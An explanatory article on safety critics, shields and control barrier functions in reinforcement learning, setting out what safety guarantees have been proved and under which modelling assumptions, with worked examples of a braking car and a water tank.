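# Safety Critics and Action Filters in Reinforcement Learning: What Has Been Proved and Under Which Assumptions

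## What are safety critics and action filters, and what can be guaranteed about them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. When the agent controls a robot, a vehicle or a power grid, some errors do damage that later learning cannot undo. Engineers can subtract reward for harmful actions, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that even a fully trained agent may still choose harmful ones.

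A safety critic estimates how likely an action is to end in failure, or how narrowly it will avoid failure. An action filter sits between the agent and its environment and either lets an action through or replaces it with a safer one. Designers often combine the two, so that the critic's estimates determine which actions the filter blocks. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated humanoid robot with 29 degrees of freedom, which had to walk while keeping its whole body out of protected regions. The robot reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward it earned without the filter. Those figures describe the trials that the team ran, whereas a theorem also covers untried runs, provided that its assumptions hold. Most of the difficulty lies in those assumptions.

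### Markov decision processes

Nearly all the theorems describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching $s'$ after taking $a$ in $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Könighofer and colleagues use the example of a delivery drone on a grid. The state is the drone's cell, the actions are the four compass directions, and wind makes the result of each action uncertain.

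A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for acting: it gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor makes distant rewards count for less, since a reward $t$ steps away gets the weight $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The value function adds up what a policy can expect to collect from a given state:

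$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big].$$

Splitting off the first term of this sum gives the Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the value of the state that follows it:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big].$$

The equation turns a sum over an endless future into a condition on single steps, so a learning algorithm can start from a poor estimate of $V^\pi$, compare the two sides on the transitions it observes, and adjust the estimate until they agree. Researchers call an estimate learned this way a critic. Many critics take an action as well as a state and estimate $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards.

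### Failure, and the states that lead to it

The failure set $F$ contains the states that the agent must avoid, such as those in which it has collided with something. A margin function $g$ is a convenient way to describe this set: $F = \{s : g(s) < 0\}$. For a drone, $g$ might be the distance from its center to the nearest wall minus its radius.

A state outside the failure set is not necessarily safe. A car doing 100 km/h twenty metres from a wall has hit nothing yet, but no driver can stop it in time. The set that matters for safety is therefore smaller than the complement of $F$. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define the maximal safe set $\Omega^*$ as the largest set of non-failure states within which some policy can keep the agent forever. An action is then safe in a state if every next state it can lead to lies in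 $\Omega^*$:

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a : \text{every } s' \text{ with } P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ lies in } \Omega^*\}.$$

This form applies to finitely many states. The continuous version replaces "every $s'$ with positive probability" with "every $s'$ in the support of the transition distribution". The set has several names. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, call it the viability kernel, and Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, call it the largest feasible set. For a small finite model, a computer can find the set by working backwards from the failure set.

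A doomed state is one that is not yet a failure but from which no policy can guarantee that failure will be avoided. Könighofer and colleagues describe a cell beside a building where a drone can fly north or east. Flying east hits the building, while flying north passes it unless the wind pushes the drone sideways into it. If the wind does so 5% of the time, a drone that flies north will get through the next step 95% of the time, but the cell is still doomed because no action reduces the chance of a crash to zero. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the stricter notion of an "irrecoverable" state, from which every sequence of actions eventually ends in failure.

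Minimal risk puts a number on the difference. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, define it as the smallest probability of ever failing that any policy can achieve from a state:

$$V_{\min}(s) = \inf_\pi \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}\big(\text{the agent ever enters } F \mid s_0 = s\big).$$

It has a Bellman equation of its own. On the failure set $V_{\min}(s) = 1$, and elsewhere

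$$V_{\min}(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\min}(s').$$

In a finite MDP, some policy attains the minimum, so the maximal safe set is the set of states with $V_{\min}(s) = 0$, and a doomed state is a non-failure state with $V_{\min}(s) > 0$. The car in front of the wall has a minimal risk of 1, and the drone has a minimal risk of 0.05 over its next step.

### What a safety critic computes

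Safety critics come in different units, and it is easy to read one as if it were another. The most common kind estimates a probability. *Learning to be Safe* (2020), an early paper on safety critics in deep reinforcement learning, trained a critic to estimate the discounted probability that the agent will fail in future. *MESA* (2021) spells out the update for such a critic. Let $c(s)$ be 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere; training then pulls the critic towards

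$$Q(s,a) = c(s) + \gamma\,(1 - c(s))\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

The critic outputs 1 at a failure state and, at any other state, $\gamma$ times its expected value at the next state. Because $\gamma$ is less than 1, the output is lower than the true probability of failure when failure is still some steps away.

The next action $a'$ in that formula comes from the agent's current policy. So the critic measures the action's risk if the agent keeps following that policy, and this may be far above the minimal risk. For example, a clumsy driver can have a high chance of crashing from a state in which a good driver would have none.

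Other critics estimate a margin. The one that Zhang and colleagues use looks for the worst moment of the future under the best available policy. With the signs arranged so that positive means safe, and for an environment without randomness, its ideal version satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = \min\big\{\, g(s),\; \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\big\}.$$

The value measures clearance, not probability, so a value of 0.3 would mean that the agent can keep at least 0.3 units of clearance forever if it takes action $a$ now and acts well afterwards.

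A critic can also return only yes or no. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) uses a function $\varphi(s,a)$ that equals 1 only if a verification procedure has proved the action safe. The function may reject a safe action because the proof attempt was too coarse, but it never accepts an unsafe one. A critic learned from data can err in either direction, so Zhang and colleagues describe theirs as a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains the critic to overestimate the probability of failure, so that it tends to err on the side of caution.

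According to *MESA*, a trained critic can be used as a constraint that shapes the policy during training, or by a filter that checks each action before the agent takes it. The same critic can be used both ways, but only the filter can intervene on the action the agent is about to take.

### The filter in the loop

With a filter in place, every step of a run goes as follows.

1. The agent observes the state $s$, and its task policy, the policy trained for reward, proposes an action $a$.
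2. The filter checks the pair $(s,a)$ with a critic, a model of the environment, or both.
3. If the action passes, the filter executes it unchanged. Otherwise it executes a substitute.
4. The environment moves to the next state and returns a reward for the action that was really executed.

The filter is a function $\phi$, and the executed action is $\phi(s,a)$. Oh and colleagues call a filter perfect if, for every state in the maximal safe set, $\phi(s,a)$ is a safe action and $\phi(s,a) = a$ whenever $a$ is already safe. The second condition concerns permissiveness, which is how many safe policies the filter leaves unchanged. A filter that always kept a drone on the ground would satisfy the first condition but block even safe flights.

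Krasowski and colleagues distinguish two ways to choose the substitute action. In replacement, the filter picks a random safe action or hands control to a failsafe controller (a backup policy). In projection, it picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. Projection is impossible when no safe action is available. Zhang and colleagues handle that case by training the filter to prefer the action with the least predicted harm. When pushed hard, their humanoid robot stopped keeping its balance and fell away from the person it was supposed to protect.

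A shield is an action filter that a designer computes from a model of the environment and a formal statement of what is unsafe. Könighofer and colleagues distinguish two ways of connecting a shield to an agent. In pre-shielding, which other authors call action masking, the agent chooses from the actions the shield allows. In post-shielding, the agent chooses freely and the shield corrects the choice afterwards, as in the loop above.

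Heck and colleagues show how to convert between a menu of allowed actions and a post-shield, which corrects unsafe choices. To build the menu from a post-shield, include every choice that the shield would leave unchanged. To build a post-shield from the menu, let the shield pass any choice on the menu and replace any other with one that uses only the safest actions. The two designs can therefore carry the same safety information, but they differ in which learning algorithms they work with. Menus need an algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and versions of several popular algorithms do, including proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning. Corrections work with any algorithm, but the designer must credit the reward to the executed action, not the proposed one.

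### Guarantees that are easy to confuse

"Safe" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a paper's abstract does not always make clear which one its theorem uses. In the table, $\delta$ and $d$ are limits the designer chooses, and $c$ is a cost the agent incurs for unsafe behaviour.

| Guarantee | Formula | During training, after it, or both? | Each run, or the average over runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
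| Failure has probability zero | $\Pr(s_t \notin F \text{ for all } t) = 1$ | Both, if a correct filter is active from the first step | Each run, with probability one |
| The probability of ever failing is at most a threshold | $\Pr(s_t \in F \text{ for some } t) \le \delta$ | Both, if a correct shield enforces it from the start; otherwise it depends on the learning method | The average: it limits the share of runs that fail, and any single run may be one of them |
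| Expected discounted cost is at most a limit | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\big] \le d$ | Often only after training; some algorithms also keep to it during training | The average |

The last row is the constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP), an MDP with a second running total for costs, in which the agent maximises reward subject to the limit $d$. It is the most widely used formulation because the cost total has the same mathematical form as the reward total, so standard methods for rewards also apply to costs.

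An agent can satisfy the constraint in a constrained MDP throughout training and still fail many times. Suppose that each failure has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, that there is no discounting, and that the limit is 0.01 expected failures per episode. An agent that exactly meets this limit has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 episodes, and will fail about 100 times in 10,000 episodes, which is a modest amount of training. That may be acceptable for a recommendation system, but it is clearly unacceptable for a surgical robot. Oh and colleagues reject the constrained MDP for safety-critical work for this reason.

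In that example expected cost and failure probability are the same number, because an episode can fail only once. They come apart when an agent can spend several steps in the failure set. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the relation, which follows from the rule that the probability of a union is at most the sum of the probabilities:

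$$\Pr(\text{ever in } F) \;\le\; \sum_t \Pr(s_t \in F) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of steps in } F].$$

A limit of 0.01 on the expected number of unsafe steps therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most 0.01. The converse is false. If one run in a hundred spends 50 steps in the failure set and the others spend none, the failure probability is 0.01 but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. Using the limit on expected unsafe steps in place of the probability limit will therefore rule out policies like this one, which meet the probability limit.

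The inequality also requires an undiscounted sum, but constrained MDPs usually discount costs. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that is certain to fail once, at step 500, has an expected discounted cost of $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.0066, so it satisfies a limit of 0.01. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable cost function can make the cost constraint imply the probability constraint, but that the two are not equivalent. The differences disappear only when the limit is exactly zero. If costs are never negative, every failure has a positive cost and the expected total is zero, then failure has probability zero.

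A constraint can be stricter than a limit on average damage without banning damage completely. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) requires that, with probability one, the agent does no more than $\Delta$ units of damage in any single run. With $\Delta = 2$, this rules out a policy that does no damage in nine runs and 20 units in the tenth, which an average limit of 2 units would permit.

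The question of timing is just as important as the choice of formula. The standard way to solve a constrained MDP is to put a price $\lambda$ on cost and search for

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_\pi \; \big(J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are expected reward and expected cost. While the agent overspends, the algorithm raises the price; once it underspends, the price falls. The policy settles at the limit only when the search has converged, and on the way there it has to overspend for the price to rise. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly observe that many constrained-MDP algorithms are safe only at convergence. The table of algorithms in the survey by Wachi and colleagues is more sobering still, since it credits some of the best-known ones, such as constrained policy optimisation, with no proved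 safety guarantee at any stage.

Some methods do better. Mestres and colleagues restrict each policy update so that it stays close to the constraint. If the initial policy meets the designer's target of a failure probability of at most $\delta$, then under smoothness and step-size conditions, all the policies over $K$ updates have a failure probability of at most $\delta + \bar c$, where $\bar c$ collects the bias and the sampling error of the estimates. This bound holds with probability at least $1 - K\bar\delta$, which is 99% for $K = 1{,}000$ and $\bar\delta = 0.00001$. An accurate statement of the result therefore needs both the chance that a run fails and the chance that the bound fails.

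With a correct filter, an agent is as safe during training as after it, even if it starts out proposing random actions. The theorem of Oh and colleagues holds for any sequence of task policies that a learning algorithm might produce, because the filter's check does not depend on how good the policy is.

### What to ask of a theorem

Every guarantee depends on something known before the agent starts acting. Vignola and colleagues state that without structural assumptions about unknown dynamics, nobody can certify any policy as safe. Their own method starts from a rough model with a known bound on its error, and from at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers everything the real system might do, including its disturbances. If the model leaves something out, the theorem remains true but the robot can still crash.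 Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep a drone out of every state labeled "collision" in the model, but cannot ensure that the vision system has classified the object ahead correctly.

The proofs also differ in what they treat as exact. The analysis in *Learning to be Safe* assumes that the critic gives the true failure probability for every state and action the agent encounters, which no neural network does. Oh and colleagues assume that a perfect filter exists and is in use. Zhang and colleagues apply a result about perfect filters to their humanoid, but state that it does not guarantee the behaviour of the deployed controller because the learned filter is only an approximation. The bound of Mestres and colleagues allows for error in the estimates, though they acknowledge that their robot experiments do not meet all of their assumptions.

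A probabilistic guarantee also depends on the horizon, the number of steps it covers. A failure risk of 0.001 per step adds up to a 63% chance of failure over 1,000 independent steps, and over an unlimited run failure becomes certain. Könighofer and colleagues therefore often state probabilistic guarantees for a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery. Even with a guarantee for 20 steps, the agent may be in a state at step 20 from which it cannot avoid failure.

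Finally, each theorem holds only from certain starting states. Oh and colleagues require every episode to begin inside the maximal safe set, because no filter can guarantee safety from a state outside it. Heck and colleagues fix a single initial state and assume its minimal risk is below the threshold. Constrained MDPs usually average over a distribution of starting states, and the average risk can be low even if failure is certain from some of them. For example, a policy that always fails from one start in a hundred and never fails from the rest has a failure probability of 0.01.

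## How can a shield guarantee that failure never happens?

The method for computing a filter from a formal rule comes from hardware and software verification. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) introduced it for reactive systems, which are programs or circuits that respond continually to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) then placed such a filter around a learning agent. Its construction, now called the classical shield, starts from a written safety rule and a rough model of the environment, and treats the environment as an opponent.

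### From a written rule to a game

Alshiekh and colleagues write the rule in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. In it, $G$ means "at every step from now on" and $X$ means "at the next step". One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank whose agent opens and closes an inlet valve. The tank must never run dry or overflow, which gives $G(\text{level} > 0)$ and $G(\text{level} < 100)$. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds. For closing, the formula is

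$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big),$$

or in words: if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for the two seconds after that.

The method covers only safety rules, which are rules whose violation always becomes certain after a finite number of steps. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety rule, because the drone might still arrive no matter how long it has already taken.

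Whether an action breaks the valve rule depends on when the valve last switched, not just on the water level. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore translate the rule into a finite automaton, a machine with a few internal states that tracks how long ago the valve last switched. A second automaton models the tank, with an open valve adding 1 to 2 litres per second and 0 to 1 litres per second flowing out. It includes no probabilities and omits energy use, which the agent is learning to reduce. Pairing the states of the two automata produces a game with 602 states. Breaking the rule now means entering a failure set $F$ of paired states, so a method for avoiding a set of states also handles rules that depend on past events.

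In this game, the agent chooses actions and the environment responds with any outcome the model permits. The agent wins if play never enters $F$. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can win whatever the environment does. When the model is an MDP, the environment can choose any next state that has positive probability, and the winning region is the maximal safe set $\Omega^*$.

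### Working backwards from failure

A computer finds $\Omega^*$ by elimination:

1. Start with $W_0$, the set of all states outside $F$.
2. For each state in the current set $W_k$, look for an action whose possible next states all lie in $W_k$.
3. Remove every state that has no such action, and call what is left $W_{k+1}$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round removes nothing. The remaining set is $\Omega^*$.

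In symbols,

$$W_{k+1} = \{s \in W_k : \text{for some } a, \text{ every } s' \text{ with } P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ lies in } W_k\}.$$

The set $W_k$ contains the states from which the agent can be sure of avoiding failure for $k$ more steps. With finitely many states the procedure must end, since every round but the last removes at least one state. Continuous states need other methods. The shield then allows exactly the actions in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$, those that cannot lead out of $\Omega^*$. For the water tank, the agent may not open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, a limit that comes from the procedure and was not written into the rule. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, and in that time up to 6 litres can flow in while nothing flows out.

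A good implementation computes a shield in time proportional to the number of transitions in the model. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shields for their grid worlds and a simulated car in two seconds or less. However, each extra variable multiplies the number of states, so designers leave out whatever does not affect safety, such as the drone's destination. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a tool that still has to list every state, which limits it to small state spaces.

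### A car in front of a wall

Suppose a car is $d$ cells from a wall and has speed $v$, a whole number from 0 to 3. At each step it changes its speed by at most one and then moves forward by the new speed. It fails if $d$ drops below 0. Braking as hard as possible is always the safest choice, so each round only has to check where braking leads. The table gives the smallest distance that remains after each round.

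| Speed $v$ | Start ($W_0$) | After round 1 ($W_1$) | After round 2 ($W_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

At speed 3, for example, the car moves at least 2 cells in the next step, so round 1 removes $d = 0$ and $d = 1$. From $d = 2$ it can brake to speed 2 and stop exactly at the wall, but round 1 has already removed the state with $d = 0$ and $v = 2$, so round 2 removes $d = 2$ as well. A third round changes nothing. The safe states are those with

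$$d \;\ge\; (v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 \;=\; \frac{v(v-1)}{2},$$

which is the car's braking distance.

If the car is at $d = 2$ with $v = 2$, braking takes it to $d = 1$ with $v = 1$, which is safe. Accelerating crashes it at once. Holding speed takes it to $d = 0$ with $v = 2$, a doomed state. A filter that checks only one step ahead would allow the agent to hold speed, whereas the shield allows only braking.

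Looking further ahead prevents failure only if the filter looks far enough. This car needs three steps, because with two the filter would still let it hold speed at $d = 5$ and $v = 3$, which leads to the doomed state $d = 2$, $v = 3$. In general, the number of steps needed equals the car's top speed. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates the same problem with a robot that falls into a vat of acid because its filter reacts too late. The backward recursion needs no preset horizon, because it runs until nothing changes.

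### Every filtered policy is safe

The safety theorem states that if a run starts in $\Omega^*$ and the filter executes only actions from $A_{\text{safe}}$, the agent never enters $F$, whatever the task policy proposes.

The proof is by induction over time. The initial state lies in $\Omega^*$ by assumption. Suppose $s_t$ lies in $\Omega^*$. Because the last round of the recursion removed nothing, $s_t$ has at least one action whose possible next states all lie in $\Omega^*$. The filter can execute any such action, and $s_{t+1}$ will also lie in $\Omega^*$. Since $\Omega^*$ contains no failure states, the agent never fails.

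The task policy does not appear in this argument at all, so even a deliberately hostile one cannot cause a failure.

### No safe policy is ever blocked

The permissiveness theorem states that if a policy avoids failure with probability one from the initial state, the filter never changes its actions. The proof uses the fact that from any removed state, meaning any state outside $W_k$, every policy has a positive probability of failing within $k$ steps.

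For $k = 0$ this is immediate, because a state outside $W_0$ is a failure state. Suppose that it holds for $k$, and take a state that the next round removes. Every action in that state can lead to a state outside $W_k$. So any policy has a positive probability of landing outside $W_k$, and from there a positive probability of failing within $k$ further steps. The product of these probabilities is positive, which proves the claim for $k + 1$.

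The filter blocks an action only if one of its possible next states lies outside $\Omega^*$. Any policy with a positive probability of taking that action therefore has a positive probability of failing, so it is not safe. The argument also shows that the minimal risk in a state removed in round $k$ is at least $p^k$, where $p$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the model.

*Games on Graphs* (2024) also numbers each state by the round in which it joins the losing set, and uses this to prove that one of the two sides can always force a win in games of this kind. The theorem also explains why the shield needs no memory beyond the current state of the game, since whether an action can lead out of $\Omega^*$ depends only on that state. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) notes that the rule of avoiding such actions captures every winning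 strategy of a safety game.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove a version of the permissiveness theorem that allows for a coarse model. Their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, the action would create a risk that no later choice could eliminate. The real environment may be less dangerous. If the inflow to the tank never actually exceeds 1.5 litres per second, the agent could safely open the valve at 94 litres, but the shield will still block that action.

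The safety theorem therefore requires the model to include every transition that can really occur, but extra transitions do no harm. They matter for the permissiveness theorem, because each one can only shrink the set of states that survives the recursion.

### What happens when an assumption fails

**A transition is missing from the model.** Suppose that the road is icy and the brakes sometimes leave the speed unchanged. At $d = 1$ and $v = 2$ the shield makes the car brake. In the shield's model, braking reduces the speed to 1, so the car moves 1 cell and stops at the wall. If the brakes slip, the car moves 2 cells and crashes. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) explicitly limits its guarantee to compatible environments, in which every possible transition fits the shield's model.

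A shield built exactly as Alshiekh and colleagues describe stops filtering actions once the environment does something the model rules out. They count the play as won at that point, because the shield only has to work where the model is right. The game then moves to what they call a paradise state, in which no action can lose, so the shield allows every action from then on.

The safety theorem does not apply when the starting state is unsafe. For example, a car that starts at $d = 2$ with $v = 3$ cannot avoid failure, so $A_{\text{safe}}$ is empty. Pranger and Könighofer's tool falls back on the least risky actions in such states, which is sensible but does not restore the guarantee.

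**The filter uses the wrong state.** Suppose the distance sensor reads one cell too far. The car is at $d = 2$ with $v = 2$, but the reading is $d = 3$, where holding speed is safe, so the filter lets the car continue into the doomed state at $d = 0$. A filter that accounted for the error would check each action against every state consistent with the reading, and here it would allow only braking. Users of Pranger and Könighofer's tool normally write their own function to translate the agent's observations into states of the model, and a mistake in that function has the same effect as a faulty sensor.

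A shield enforces only the rule it is given, and that rule may leave out some kinds of harm. Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a shield on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers while avoiding or destroying other objects. Their rule required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and forbade it to surface without divers while it had enough oxygen. The shielded agent never broke the rule, but the rule did not cover collisions, so the shield did nothing to prevent them.

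### Probabilities do not matter, only possibilities

Both proofs depend only on which transition probabilities are zero, so lowering a probability from 0.5 to 0.001 does not change $\Omega^*$. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) states that, in systems without choices, the set of states that reach a target with probability zero depends only on which transitions are possible.

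This helps a designer who knows what can happen but not how often. Pranger and Könighofer trained an agent to reach a goal in a grid world without being caught by an adversary on a fixed patrol. They designed the shield without using the patrol route and assumed that the adversary would always make the worst possible move, so the shield's guarantee did not depend on how the adversary actually behaved. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and avoided the adversary, while the unshielded agent kept getting caught throughout training.

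It is hard to establish from data that something cannot happen. A transition with probability 0.001 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 trials, and a model that uses the observed frequencies as its probabilities would then give it probability zero. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) write in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that designers seldom know the safety-relevant dynamics. Their experiments show that shields built on such point estimates can violate safety.

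Including every conceivable transition can also make a shield too restrictive. Suppose that each attempt to brake has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the car's speed unchanged. In the game, the environment can make every attempt fail and send any moving car into the wall, so the recursion removes every state with $v \ge 1$. A parked car is still safe, but the shield never lets it move, because moving would take it into a removed state. The recursion removes even the state at speed 1 and ten cells from the wall, just as it removes states from which a crash is certain. A car that keeps braking from there crashes only if the brakes fail eleven times in a row, which has probability $10^{-66}$.

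Experiments show that a strict shield can block most of the actions an agent would choose and can lower its reward. Heck and colleagues applied the classical shield to agents trained only for reward. It allowed 77% of their actions in a power-management task, 21% and 16% in two drone-delivery tasks, and only 2% in a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit. The shield kept the probability of failure at zero in all four tasks. Könighofer and colleagues tested drones in a windy grid world. A drone whose shield tolerated no risk over the next 20 steps learned to fly all the way around the buildings, and it earned less reward than drones whose shields tolerated a few percent risk.

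If every action in every state carries some risk of immediate failure, the first round removes them all and no shield exists. Könighofer and colleagues then advise lowering the safety requirement to accept some positive probability of failure. Heck and colleagues prove that, under this weaker requirement, no shield can guarantee both safety and full permissiveness in every MDP.

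## How are filters certified for continuous systems?

The elimination procedure for finite models visits every state, which is impossible when position and speed can take any real value. An engineer can lay a grid over the state space and run a similar procedure on the grid points, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a survey of filters for robots, puts the practical limit at six continuous variables. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) still reports the same exponential growth. The humanoid robot of Zhang and colleagues needs at least 58 variables, a position and a velocity for each degree of freedom.

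The safety proof uses only two properties of the maximal safe set $\Omega^*$: it contains no failure state, and every state in it has an action that keeps the system inside. A smaller set with both properties is therefore enough, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) notes. Control theorists call a set with the second property controlled-invariant.

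A smaller set makes the filter more restrictive, as in the earlier example of the drone whose filter keeps it on the ground. The difficulty is finding a set large enough to be useful and proving that some available action always keeps the system inside it.

### What the constructions have in common

The system's dynamics are $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k)$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ the control input (the action), and $d$ a disturbance, which covers whatever the model cannot predict, such as wind or motor wear. Hsu and colleagues show that every filter in their survey has three parts: a backup policy, a monitor that checks proposed inputs, and a rule for intervening.

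The monitor is a function $\Delta(x,u)$, and input $u$ passes the check in state $x$ if the value is nonnegative. The value may be nonnegative only if $x is not a failure state and the backup policy can keep the system safe forever after input $u$, for any disturbance within its bound. The only requirement on the intervention rule is that the executed input must pass whenever the backup policy's input passes. The theorem is that if the backup policy's input passes in the initial state, the system never fails under any task policy.

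The proof is by induction and requires that, after any approved input, the monitor approves the backup policy's input in the next state. These two definitions do not guarantee this. A monitor could satisfy both and suddenly start rejecting every input, and the filter could then execute any input. Each construction below guarantees the property differently, and most of the assumptions serve that purpose.

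### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h$ assigns each state a number, with $h(x) \ge 0$ only in states outside the failure set. In the discrete-time definition that *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses, every state with $h(x) \ge 0$ must have an available input $u$ such that

$$h(f(x,u)) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,h(x), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

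Among the inputs that satisfy this inequality, the filter executes the one closest to the task policy's proposal. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the system may lose at most 10% of its remaining margin $h$ per step, while $\alpha = 1$ only requires the next state to have $h \ge 0$.

The safety proof takes one line, which *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) spells out. If $h(x_0) \ge 0$ and the inequality holds at every step, then

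$$h(x_k) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_{k-1}) \ge \dots \ge (1-\alpha)^k\, h(x_0) \ge 0.$$

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem Nagumo proved in the 1940s, which states that a system stays in a set exactly when $h$ does not decrease at the set's boundary. Some earlier barrier methods required that $h$ never decrease anywhere, which would stop a car from approaching an obstacle. The modern condition lets $h$ decrease while it is still positive. If the condition can also be satisfied outside the set, enforcing it moves the system back towards the set after a small violation, because a negative $h$ must then rise towards zero.

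The induction does not show how to find $h$. Ames and colleagues describe one method, which is to choose an evasive manoeuvre, follow it from state $x$, and let $h(x)$ be the smallest safety margin along the way. The manoeuvre then always satisfies the barrier condition, because taking a step along it cannot lower the smallest margin still to come.

### A car twelve metres from a wall

For a car at distance $d$ from a wall, moving at speed $v$, the natural manoeuvre is to brake at the maximum rate $b$. The car then stops after $v^2/(2b)$ metres, so

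$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

A car moving at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop, so if the wall is 12 m away, the barrier value $h$ is 2 m. Ames and colleagues use a barrier of the same form to keep a small wheeled robot in its lane.

Suppose that the filter acts every 0.1 s and the acceleration $u$ stays constant in between. After one step the speed is $10 + 0.1u$ and the distance is $11 - 0.005u$, which gives

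$$h_{\text{next}} = 11 - 0.005u - \frac{(10+0.1u)^2}{10} = 1 - 0.205u - 0.001u^2.$$

If the car can accelerate and brake at up to 5 m/s², the filter allows the following range.

| $\alpha$ | Smallest allowed $h_{\text{next}}$ | Allowed accelerations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 m | −5 to −3.98 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 1.0 m | −5 to 0 m/s² |
| 1 | 0 m | −5 to 4.77 m/s² |

If the task policy proposes 2 m/s², the filter with $\alpha = 1$ does not change the proposal, the one with $\alpha = 0.5$ makes the car hold its speed, and the one with $\alpha = 0.1$ makes it brake at 3.98 m/s². All three are safe. The most permissive filter, $\alpha = 1$, can let the car use up its whole margin in a single step, after which the car must brake as hard as it can until it stops at the wall. Checking only at the end of each step is enough here because the car moves in one direction. Hsu and colleagues warn that, in general,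 a discrete-time proof does not cover the moments between steps.

If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², but the designer still uses $b = 5$, the best the car can achieve is $h_{\text{next}} = 1.61$ m, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ no input satisfies the condition. With $\alpha = 1$ the filter still finds solutions, which is worse, because the car needs 16.7 m to stop and can no longer avoid the wall. At 10 m from the wall and 10 m/s, even full braking gives $h_{\text{next}} = -0.39$ m, so the filter with $\alpha = 1$ has no solution either. This does not contradict the theorem, because $h$ is not a control barrier function for a car with these brakes. Ames and colleagues assume unlimited inputs for their basic filter and treat input limits separately.

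Using only the distance, $h = d$, fails for a related reason. Acceleration changes the speed first and the distance only later, so at 8 m from the wall and 10 m/s the condition with $\alpha = 0.1$ would require braking at 40 m/s². Ames and colleagues handle such cases with exponential barrier functions, which also constrain how fast $h$ changes.

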